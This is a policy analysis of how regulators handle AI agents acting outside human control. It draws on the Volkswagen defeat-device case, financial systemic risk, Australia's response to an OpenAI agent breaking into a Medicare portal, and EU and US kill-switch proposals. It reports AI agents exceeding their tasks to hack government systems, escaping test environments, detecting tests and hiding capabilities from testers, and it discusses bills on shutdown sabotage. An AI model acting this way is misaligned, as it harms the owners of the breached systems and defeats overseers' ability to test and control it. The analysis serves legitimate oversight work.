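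The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), published in February and in effect since 20 April, revoked the 2009 finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. The agency argued that it had never had the power to act on these gases under the provision for vehicles, because "air pollution" there means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. The Supreme Court interpreted a different term, "air pollutant", in 2007, and much of the litigation will probably be about whether the difference matters. The agency added that even eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature by less than the margin of error in measuring it, but it made no new scientific finding that the gases are safe.

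Only the standards for vehicles depended directly on the 2009 finding. Rules for power plants, aircraft and oil and gas facilities have their own legal basis, although the EPA has since repealed part of its carbon limits for power plants as well. A coalition of 24 states and several groups of other petitioners have challenged the rescission. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program notes that some also object to the procedure, because the EPA relied on technical analyses it carried out after public comment had closed. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on 19 November. If the courts accept that the EPA has no authority, a later administration will need a new law to restore the finding.

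The EPA's retreat has put the government in an awkward position in a separate lawsuit. Boulder, a city in Colorado, is suing oil companies over climate damage, and the Justice Department has told the Supreme Court that such matters belong to the EPA as the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases. Environmental lawyers replied that the EPA cannot be the main regulator of something it says it has no power to regulate (Chemnick, 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*). When a supervisor gives up part of its mandate, the hazard remains, and other institutions, in this case state courts that have no engineers, try to deal with it.

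### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen broke a clear EU law. Since 2007, a regulation on vehicle emissions has prohibited defeat devices, which it defines as any design element that senses conditions such as speed, temperature or engine revolutions in order to weaken the emission controls in normal use. The regulation allows narrow exceptions, for example to protect the engine against damage. Legislators had foreseen cheating, but the official test could not detect it.

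That test took place on rollers in a laboratory, lasted about 20 minutes and always followed the same sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. During the test, the engine ran cleanly. On the road, the software relaxed the emissions controls and the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

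Outsiders found the gap between emissions in the laboratory and on the road. In 2013, West Virginia University engineers drove three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment for a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly kept to the limit, so the equipment and roads could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

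The engineers had not proved that anyone was cheating. After they published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, which achieved little. The company admitted cheating in September 2015, when California's air regulator and the EPA made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

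European authorities had less excuse than the Americans. The Commission's own research centre had published road measurements in 2011 showing that diesel cars emitted several times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A European Parliament committee of inquiry later found that no authority in the EU had looked for defeat devices before the scandal. Many officials assumed that road and test results differed because the test was unrealistic. This was partly true, and it made it easy not to investigate further. Authorities also had little reason to be strict, because a manufacturer could choose which country's authority would approve a model, and the approval was valid throughout the EU.

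The EU changed both the test and the supervision. Officials had been working on a road test since 2011, and the EU quickly wrote it into law after the scandal. New models have had to pass it since September 2017 and all new cars since September 2019. A car drives on public roads with measuring equipment attached, in traffic and weather that nobody can reproduce exactly, so there is no fixed pattern for software to recognise. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, a concession to manufacturers that several cities challenged in court. Manufacturers also had to tell the authorities about any software that changes the emission controls and explain why it does so.

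Under Regulation 2018/858, each EU member state has had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations since September 2020. The Commission no longer depends on the authority that approved a car, because it can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2020 that software that improves a car's emissions results when it detects a test is a defeat device, even if the same clean setting sometimes switches on in ordinary driving. The court also narrowly interpreted the exception for protecting the engine, so a manufacturer cannot justify such a device by saying it prevents gradual wear.

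### Banks that looked safe one by one

Before the financial crisis, EU banking law required supervisors to review each bank's arrangements and evaluate the risks it faced, but not the risks it created for others. British law was similar in effect. It gave the Financial Services Authority four objectives: market confidence, public awareness, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. Parliament added financial stability only in 2010.

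Supervisors who each examine one bank might find nothing wrong with any of them and still miss the risk that one bank's losses can spread to the others. Suppose ten banks each have assets of €100 billion and capital of €5 billion, and all hold the same kind of mortgage bond. One bank makes a loss and sells bonds to reduce its risk, as a careful supervisor would want. The sale pushes down the price, and each of the other nine banks loses €2 billion. Each now has only €3 billion of capital and therefore a reason to sell too, which pushes the price down further.

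Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, met its capital requirements in the summer of 2007 and had just announced a higher dividend. It depended on borrowing in financial markets, and in August many banks lost access to those markets at once. By September its customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. A year later the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the crisis spread around the world.

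The Commission asked a group under Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, to find out what had gone wrong with supervision. The group concluded in its February 2009 report that supervisors had concentrated on individual firms and given too little attention to the system as a whole. EU legislators followed the group's advice and created the European Systemic Risk Board, which began work around the end of 2010. The board brings together central bankers and supervisors from all the member states to look for risks that could disrupt the financial system and seriously harm the wider economy.

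The Board can demand data but cannot give orders. It issues warnings and recommendations, and anyone who receives a recommendation must act on it or explain why not. In 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets, and their governments and central banks decided what to do. Because the Board cannot give orders, a determined government can easily ignore it, but nobody has had much reason to challenge it in court.

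The United States gave its equivalent more power and had more trouble. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in July 2010 and let it place large financial companies other than banks under stricter supervision. In 2014 the Council chose MetLife, an insurer, and MetLife sued. Although the law explicitly gave the Council authority over system-wide risk, a federal judge cancelled the decision in 2016 because the Council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into difficulty and had ignored the costs of the extra supervision.

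### How far courts let an agency go

When the tobacco case was decided, American courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. This rule was known as the *Chevron* doctrine, after a 1984 judgment. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. They may still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency.

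*Loper Bright* makes it harder for a supervisor to stretch an old law to cover a new hazard. It can also help a supervisor that wants to do less, and the EPA quotes it in the rescission to support its narrower reading of the Clean Air Act. The FDA would have lost with or without *Loper Bright*, because the Court held that Congress had already settled the question. The decision has hurt supervisors with modest claims about unclear words more than those with ambitious claims.

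The best-known limit on discretion in EU law concerns which bodies may exercise it. In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, let private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, objected to its bill. The Court of Justice ruled in 1958 that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court could check their use against objective criteria, but could not delegate discretion so wide that it amounted to making economic policy.

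Lawyers later applied the *Meroni* judgment to EU agencies, and for decades many of them thought it ruled out agencies with real power. The reforms that followed the financial crisis created the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) as well as the Systemic Risk Board. A 2012 regulation then let ESMA ban short selling in an emergency. (Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.) The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA the kind of discretion that *Meroni* prohibits.

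In 2014, the Court of Justice upheld ESMA's power to impose bans. ESMA could act only if a threat to the markets or to financial stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult the Systemic Risk Board, and its bans expired unless it renewed them. The Court considered these conditions precise enough for judges to check. An EU agency can therefore have strong powers over an unpredictable danger, as long as legislators specify in advance when it can use them.

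*Meroni* does not restrict the AI Office directly, because the Office is part of the Commission and not a separate agency. The Commission can use only the powers that the treaties and the AI Act give it, and when it writes detailed rules it cannot change the essential elements of the Act. It is unclear whether those powers include ordering interim measures against a model. *Meroni* would become important if legislators moved the supervision of AI to an independent agency. A power to suspend a model that has copied its own weights out of secure storage would then be much easier to defend in court than a power to withdraw any model the agency considers dangerous.

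EU judges have never had an equivalent of *Chevron*, so in one respect *Loper Bright* brought American law closer to EU law. But EU courts give more weight to a law's purpose and preamble than American courts do, and they usually leave the Commission some room in complex technical assessments, which they check for manifest errors. The Commission could cite the passage on control in recital 110 to argue that an agent's escape is evidence of a systemic risk, and it would have a fair chance of succeeding. An American agency with the same text might first have to show that Congress clearly meant to give it authority over such an important industry. Even in the EU, a law's purpose does not override its plain wording, such as the Act's exclusion of prototypes.

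### What carries over to AI

The AI Office is in a position like the EPA's in 2007. Its definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include harm to society as a whole, and it has no history of denying that loss of control falls within its remit. A national authority that treats a harmless break-in as a threat to fundamental rights would be closer to the FDA in 1996. The wording of the law might cover such a case, but the procedure around it was designed for other problems, and the authority would soon have to name a type of breach that the law does not contain.

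Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents with untraceable behaviour cannot meet the AI Act's requirements. If they are right, strict enforcement would remove a class of products that EU legislators evidently want on the market. In the tobacco case, the Supreme Court treated a similar result as a sign that the FDA had misread its law. A European court might be equally reluctant to read the AI Act that way, although the Act, unlike the American drug law, expressly applies to these products. Congress resolved the problem by writing a new standard for tobacco, which nobody could make safe, and legislators may have to do something similar for agents.

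The AI Act has only a partial counterpart to the FDA's power to add new products. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the areas the list already covers and only by comparing their risks to health, safety or fundamental rights with those of uses already listed. It could therefore add another use in education or policing, but not coding agents in general on the grounds that they sometimes escape.

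The Volkswagen case is the closest precedent for deception, because some AI models can also detect when they are being tested. Outsiders could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, as they did with the cars. But the engineers in California measured a single quantity, and the Volkswagens exceeded the limit on almost every trip, whereas an AI agent may misbehave very rarely. If it oversteps its task once in 5,000 jobs, a tester has to watch about 15,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Anyone could also obtain a Jetta, but outsiders cannot buy access to a prototype that stays inside a laboratory. Carmakers have a duty to disclose software that changes the emission controls, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI behaviour that nobody programmed.

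The lesson from banking is that when products share a component, someone has to put together the incidents that different national authorities see. If many companies build agents on one faulty model, each authority may see only a single odd incident. The AI Act borrows the term "systemic risk" but ties it to a model's capabilities, while in finance the term refers to connections between institutions. Many cheap agents that interact badly could therefore be a systemic risk in the financial sense without meeting the Act's definition. A board that only warns would be quick to set up and would raise no problem under *Meroni*. It would have less data than the financial board it is modelled on, because banks report their assets and debts in standard form and no comparable reports exist on how often agents disobey.

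The four cases also differ greatly in how long they took.

| Hazard | Early warning | First effective response | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tobacco | Petition to the FDA, 1977 | Act of Congress, June 2009 | 32 years |
| Greenhouse gases | Petition to the EPA, October 1999 | First standards for cars, 2010 | Over 10 years |
| Cars that detect tests | Road measurements, May 2014 | Road tests for new models, September 2017 | Over 3 years |
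| System-wide financial risk | Run on Northern Rock, September 2007 | Systemic Risk Board, December 2010 | Over 3 years |

The starting dates are debatable. For example, the car test took more than six years if counted from the Commission's own road measurements in 2011. Still, the two faster responses followed a public scandal or crisis after which legislators rewrote the rules, while the two slower ones involved years of argument over what an old law already allowed. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule. The faster route also involved serious harm, since millions of people lost their jobs in the financial crisis before the Board was created.

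A regulator's response to an unforeseen hazard may not last. The EPA's authority to regulate greenhouse gases rested on one reading of a general definition, and after 16 years a new administration adopted another. Much of the EU's material on loss of control is in recitals, guidelines and a voluntary code. The Commission can rewrite its guidelines without a vote in Parliament, which makes them easier to update as the technology changes but also easier to weaken.

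Even three years would be slow for AI. Only about two months separated the takeover of the German wiki from the attack on Hugging Face. The prototype that led the attack could be obsolete before a legislator had drafted a first amendment to the law.

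## Australia: from existing regulators to a planned AI safety regulator

In December 2025 Australia's government decided to leave AI to its existing regulators. Eleven months later it announced a new AI safety regulator, because an OpenAI agent had since broken into a government website. It has not yet changed the law. The episode is the fullest test so far of whether existing bodies can deal with AI that acts outside human control.

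### The National AI Plan

The Australian Government's National AI Plan left each agency and regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on risks, describes existing law as largely technology-neutral, meaning it can apply to AI without mentioning it. Consumer law covers faulty AI products, the Therapeutic Goods Administration oversees AI in medical device software, and the Department of Home Affairs leads on national security. The government had earlier proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI but abandoned them, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

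The plan's main new institution was an AI Safety Institute, with A$30 million in funding and no statutory powers. The institute itself would study and test for "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and the way developers build and train it. It would also advise regulators on "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses the system, and the regulators would report any gaps in the law back to it.

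An agent's tendency to exceed its task is an upstream risk, so the institute could study loss of control but could not order a company to act on it. The regulators could give orders, but only about harms in their own fields.

Experts disagreed about the plan from the start. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, told IDM that the plan was "like trying to regulate drones with road rules", because agents carry out tasks as well as producing text. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the plan because she thought AI's uses were so varied that it made sense to look for gaps in existing law first. That approach works if someone finds the gaps before they lead to an incident.

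### The Medicare incident

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the safeguards that the company's public models usually have. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into Services Australia's portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme that the agency runs, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

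This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Some reports give the date as 18 June, which was still the date in California. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) adds some later steps from the Guardian's reporting.

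| Date (2026) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 September | After the weekend, staff start to check whether the vulnerability is real |
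| 15 September | They confirm it and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and most of that delay was at OpenAI. Up to 54 days passed before the company documented the incident, and it waited another 29 before telling anyone in Australia. OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing old test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It has said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Australia had no counterpart to the AI Act's duty to report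 serious incidents, so OpenAI had no AI-specific deadline.

The nine days inside the government had a different cause. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", so Services Australia's cybersecurity team confirmed the flaw and worked on fixing it, as it would have if a student had reported it. The team had no reason to ask why an agent with a research task had attacked a government server, or whether OpenAI's other agents were doing the same. Those questions were relevant to the AI Safety Institute, but it was among the last to learn of the attack.

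OpenAI had also thought of the incident as a technical matter. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that staff had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He conceded that it would have been better to go directly to government officials, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

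OpenAI's models also accessed systems other than the portal. In late September the company named four agencies whose systems the models had accessed in June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. By October it had notified the government about a sixth website. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems in its transcripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Both companies based their reports on searches of their own logs.

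### The data breach scheme

The existing reporting duty closest to this case is the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme under the Privacy Act 1988. An organisation must notify the people affected and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) if someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds and this is likely to cause serious harm to any of those people. An organisation that only suspects such a breach must assess it, normally within 30 days. Angelene Falk, then the information commissioner, urged organisations to treat the 30 days as a maximum and finish much sooner, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Latest data breach report shows privacy risks; Medibank update*.

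On the known facts, the Medicare incident probably did not trigger the scheme. OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Non-public statistics can occasionally identify someone, for example if only one patient in a small town had a certain operation. But the scheme also requires that serious harm be likely, and nobody has described how the agent's access could have caused any.

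This conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's own review. The agent could run commands on the server, so it may have been able to read more than it did. Services Australia did not notice the intrusion at the time and had to work out nearly three months later what the agent had taken.

Even if the breach had involved thousands of patient records, the duty to report it would have fallen on Services Australia, because the scheme applies to whoever holds the information. OpenAI knew about the break-in at least four weeks before Services Australia did, but the scheme did not oblige it to report what its agent had done to someone else's server. Services Australia's 30 days would have begun only when it had grounds to suspect a breach, which was on 11 September at the earliest.

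The scheme works better for the kind of case it was written for, such as when attackers stole data from MediSecure, an electronic prescription company, in 2024. MediSecure notified the OAIC, which opened preliminary inquiries into whether the company had complied with the scheme. The OAIC's *Statement on MediSecure data breach* (2024) describes this as its usual process. The people at risk were patients whose details criminals could sell, whereas after the Medicare incident they were whoever the next agent might attack.

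The privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, has commented on AI companies in general without ruling on whether the Medicare incident was notifiable. At an online event held by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she said that companies calling for more regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". In her view, they had largely ignored existing cybersecurity frameworks, which were directly relevant to events at the leading AI companies.

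Kind is right that existing law offered some protection. The Privacy Act requires organisations to protect the personal information they hold and limits how they may collect it. If the agent had copied patient records, she could have asked OpenAI on what basis it had collected them. When an incident involves no personal information, however, her office has little to investigate. Its workload is also growing, with complaints up 60% between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 financial years.

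The other existing bodies had similar limits. The agent was not a medical device, and no consumer had bought it. The Australian Signals Directorate could help secure the server but does not supervise AI developers. Police enforce computer-crime laws, but the main offences require someone who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI intended the agent to enter the portal, it is hard to identify such a person. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites the Guardian's report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

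### The rapid review

On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review. Its *Terms of Reference* attributed the incident to a non-public model's "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task", so the government now recognised that the problem went beyond a faulty website. The review was to examine reporting duties and their thresholds, information sharing within government, AI companies' obligations, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents.

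The department worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. They knew the facts best, but they were also examining their own performance.

The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. This would be a major change from rules that depend on harm. Under a duty to report misaligned behaviour, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on the portal whether or not the agent had seen any personal information. Such a duty could also cover the German wiki case, or a model that hides its abilities from testers. But the recommendation does not define misaligned behaviour, and a broad definition could lead to the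 many trivial reports that the AI Act's harm threshold is meant to prevent.

Under Recommendation 4, the government is to explore protections, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, for developers and others who report near misses. When a company tells the Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator about a cyber incident, those rules let them use the information to respond to the attack, but generally not to build a case against the company. A similar rule for near misses would encourage early reports, but it could also prevent the new regulator from acting on an admission of wrongdoing unless it found the same facts elsewhere.

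Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider changing the criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Another is a failure-to-prevent offence, which would apply if a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under that offence, prosecutors would no longer have to find a person who intended the break-in. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

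Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery, under which a company is liable if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. But bribery is itself a crime, and a court can establish whether it took place. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, so legislators would have to define "harmful conduct" from scratch and decide which precautions are reasonable. In the Medicare case, the agent needed the internet for its research, so a sealed sandbox would not have been realistic. OpenAI would have needed to limit what the agent could do online and have someone monitor whether it kept to those limits. Kwon says the company has since added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in ways it should not.

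### What is decided and what is open

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further at his press conference than the recommendations do. He announced that a law would create a regulator and set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). (Frontier companies are those that develop the most advanced models.) Bot Mutiny lists six planned duties for these companies:

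- keeping security controls in place at every stage, from development to deployment;
- finding and managing the serious risks that their models pose;
- telling the government quickly about incidents;
- letting outside experts evaluate their models;
- publishing their safety and security frameworks and keeping them up to date;
- adapting to new standards as the technology changes.

News reports differ on how firm these duties are. Xinhua reports that the standards "will require" independent evaluation, security controls and notification. The Guardian, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, wrote that the government would consider the six duties, which would not commit it to imposing them. Either way, companies have no new obligations yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations contain no reporting rule and no start date.

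| Matter | Announced as policy | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | A dedicated AI safety regulator with significant penalties | Size of the penalties, budget and staff |
| Companies covered | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Which companies count as frontier |
| Reporting | Rapid notification of incidents | The deadline, and whether misaligned behaviour and near misses count |
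| Testing | Independent assessments by the AI Safety Institute | Which models it will see, and when |
| Criminal law | A commitment to update it | Both options in Recommendation 8 |
| Timing | A bill in parliament in 2027 | When the duties would apply |

The first duty on the list is the most important for loss of control. If security controls must cover every stage of development, the regulator could examine a model that is still in training, without the dispute over unreleased models that the EU faces. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was such a model. But the duty would still depend on the developer's connection with Australia. OpenAI does business there, but an agent from a company with no Australian customers could attack the same portal, and the regulator would have no one it could fine.

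Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether the June incident would have breached the planned laws. Under the announced duties, OpenAI's delay of four weeks or more would very probably count as a failure to notify rapidly. Whether the break-in itself would count as a breach depends on a standard for security controls that nobody has written yet.

### Objections

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, doubts that the government has the staff for its plan. The society's chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where the plan provides for the people who will test models and investigate incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute is to carry out the assessments, but the government set the institute's A$30 million budget when the institute had only an advisory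 role.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, expects fines to achieve little because the companies are so wealthy, and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable. A fine that rises with a company's turnover can still matter, but the government has not said how it will calculate penalties. Personal liability would get executives' attention, but it could also make staff reluctant to write down what they notice, and investigators depend on those records.

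Others may ask whether Australia needs a new regulator, since the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the review had found the country's cyber defences to be strong and its agencies among the best in the world. Outsiders cannot check this finding because the government has released only the recommendations, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The timeline gives some grounds for doubting the finding. Burke said that AI had cut the time needed to exploit a security flaw to about ten hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*), and OpenAI's warning went unread for more than three times as long.

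The plan could also give the state too much power. In October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A model that can find a flaw in a Medicare portal can also find flaws in other people's systems. The Signals Directorate protects Australian networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it could use models it received for safety testing to attack those networks. A vague offence of failing to prevent "harmful conduct" would give the government more leverage over companies.

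The Medicare incident supports the opposite view, since the government had too little power to find out what had happened. But the bill can give a regulator access to logs and models without giving intelligence agencies the same access for their own purposes. It could limit that access to safety testing and let courts review the regulator's orders. The committee also proposed a permanent parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and review new regulation. This inquiry could check how the regulator uses its powers if its members are allowed to see the findings that the government keeps secret.

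## Proposals to widen the mandates

Australia's government has chosen to write a new law. Some smaller proposals would need only a document from the European Commission, and others only a changed definition in the AI Act. In the United States, members of Congress have introduced bills that would let a federal department stop a model.

### Guidance and standards under existing law

Providers of models with systemic risk must already reduce the risk of losing control of those models, but the Code of Practice gives little detail on how. Gardhouse and Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit that studies AI governance, want the AI Office to issue guidance on which safeguards are adequate for agents. They also want the Office to explain how far a provider must foresee the agents that other companies will build on its model, and who is responsible for harm that arises only when agents interact.

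The guidance could state, for example, that an agent must never be able to edit its own activity log. An inspector could check this in an afternoon, and a provider that did something else would have to explain why its solution was as good. The Office could use the guidance at once, because the duty in Article 55 already applies. But guidance does not bind a court, and it cannot extend the Act to any prototype that the Act excludes. The Office would also have to know which measures work, and although rules about logs and permissions are fairly easy to write, nobody has a reliable method for making a model honest with its testers.

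European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards for high-risk systems at the Commission's request. A system that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. In May 2026 the standards were late and due by the end of the year. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask the drafters to cover agents explicitly, starting with human oversight, the personal data agents collect as they work, and accuracy in open-ended tasks. A good standard could make the "stop" button testable, for example by listing the actions an agent must finish or reverse before it halts. It would still not cover ordinary coding agents, which are not high-risk.

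Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* concentrates on agents from different companies that work together. Nugteren is a policy fellow at Mila, a Canadian AI institute, and also works at Microsoft AI. She cites an experiment in which two models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. The experiment concerned deliberate misuse of combined models, so it provides little evidence about agents that go wrong without anyone misusing them, but it does show that testing each model separately can miss a danger.

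Nugteren wants standards to include tests of such interactions. She also proposes that agents carry verifiable identifiers and that companies keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. In research she cites, an AI system correctly identified which agent had caused a group's failure 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Identifiers would help a supervisor match two companies' reports about one incident, but would help less with an agent that evades a website's restrictions, because it may also omit its identifier.

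Almost everyone wants guidance and standards, which gives them a clear political advantage. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations. The two groups disagreed about much of the AI Act, but both asked for timely guidance and harmonised standards.

### Changing the triggers

Most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to coding agents, because the Act classifies systems by their use. Nugteren discusses a "risk jump" proposed by the legal scholars Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo, which would make any system above a certain level of autonomy high-risk, whatever its purpose. She supports the principle but would treat autonomy as a matter of degree. She would also consider whether an agent can start tasks on its own long after anyone instructed it, and which tools it can use. An agent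 that only queries a search engine is much less worrying than one with access to a bank account.

This change would help national authorities more than any other. They could apply the oversight rules to a coding agent, and use Article 82 if the agent complied but was still dangerous. However, Nugteren expects the Commission to act under Article 7, which is too narrow for a general autonomy threshold. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act instead, and they have just postponed the high-risk rules.

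The Commission has taken a smaller step. According to Nugteren, its draft guidelines of May 2026 treat linked components that together influence a high-risk decision as a single system, so a company cannot avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment agent into harmless-looking parts.

An amendment to Article 3(49) would require companies to report some misbehaviour even if it causes none of the four harms. Australia's review recommended considering such a duty, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, contains usable wording. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes losing control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer must report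 within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

With that wording in the AI Act, the takeover of the German wiki would have been reportable without any argument over whether it damaged property. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company could still argue that an agent that strayed from its task for ten minutes was never out of control. The wording also does little to get near misses reported. The bill would require large developers to send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The EU could require a similar periodic summary of near misses, which would show the AI Office the pattern without a separate report for every event.

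Duties that start before release would close the gap that leaves prototypes uncovered. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told The Next Web in July that companies should take "preventive action, not merely corrective action after harm has occurred". The FRONTIER Act applies to a developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model, and requires large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. To impose duties before release, the EU would have to narrow the exclusion in Article 3(63). It could spare universities by limiting the change to companies that already sell a model with systemic risk, but a company that had never sold anything in the EU would then remain outside the law until its first launch, however capable its prototype.

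### New powers in the United States

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to suspend or shut down their most expensive models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, could order a suspension or shutdown after a "covered incident". Some incidents would qualify even if they caused no harm. These include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, a model concealing a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

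The definition matches the behaviour seen in 2026 more closely than anything in the AI Act does. Yet the bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the attack began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". It might more easily cover the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, because that agent was doing a research task.

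The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the main AI bill before Congress. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and license independent verifiers. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had checked proved to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

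The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. Renewal would require new findings.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

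| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | Companies report covered incidents within 15 days | Developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment |
| When the government can stop a model | After a covered incident, even a harmless one | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Practically the same thresholds |
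| Unreleased models | Doubtful, and not in structured testing | Yes, including development and internal use | The government could block release or use |

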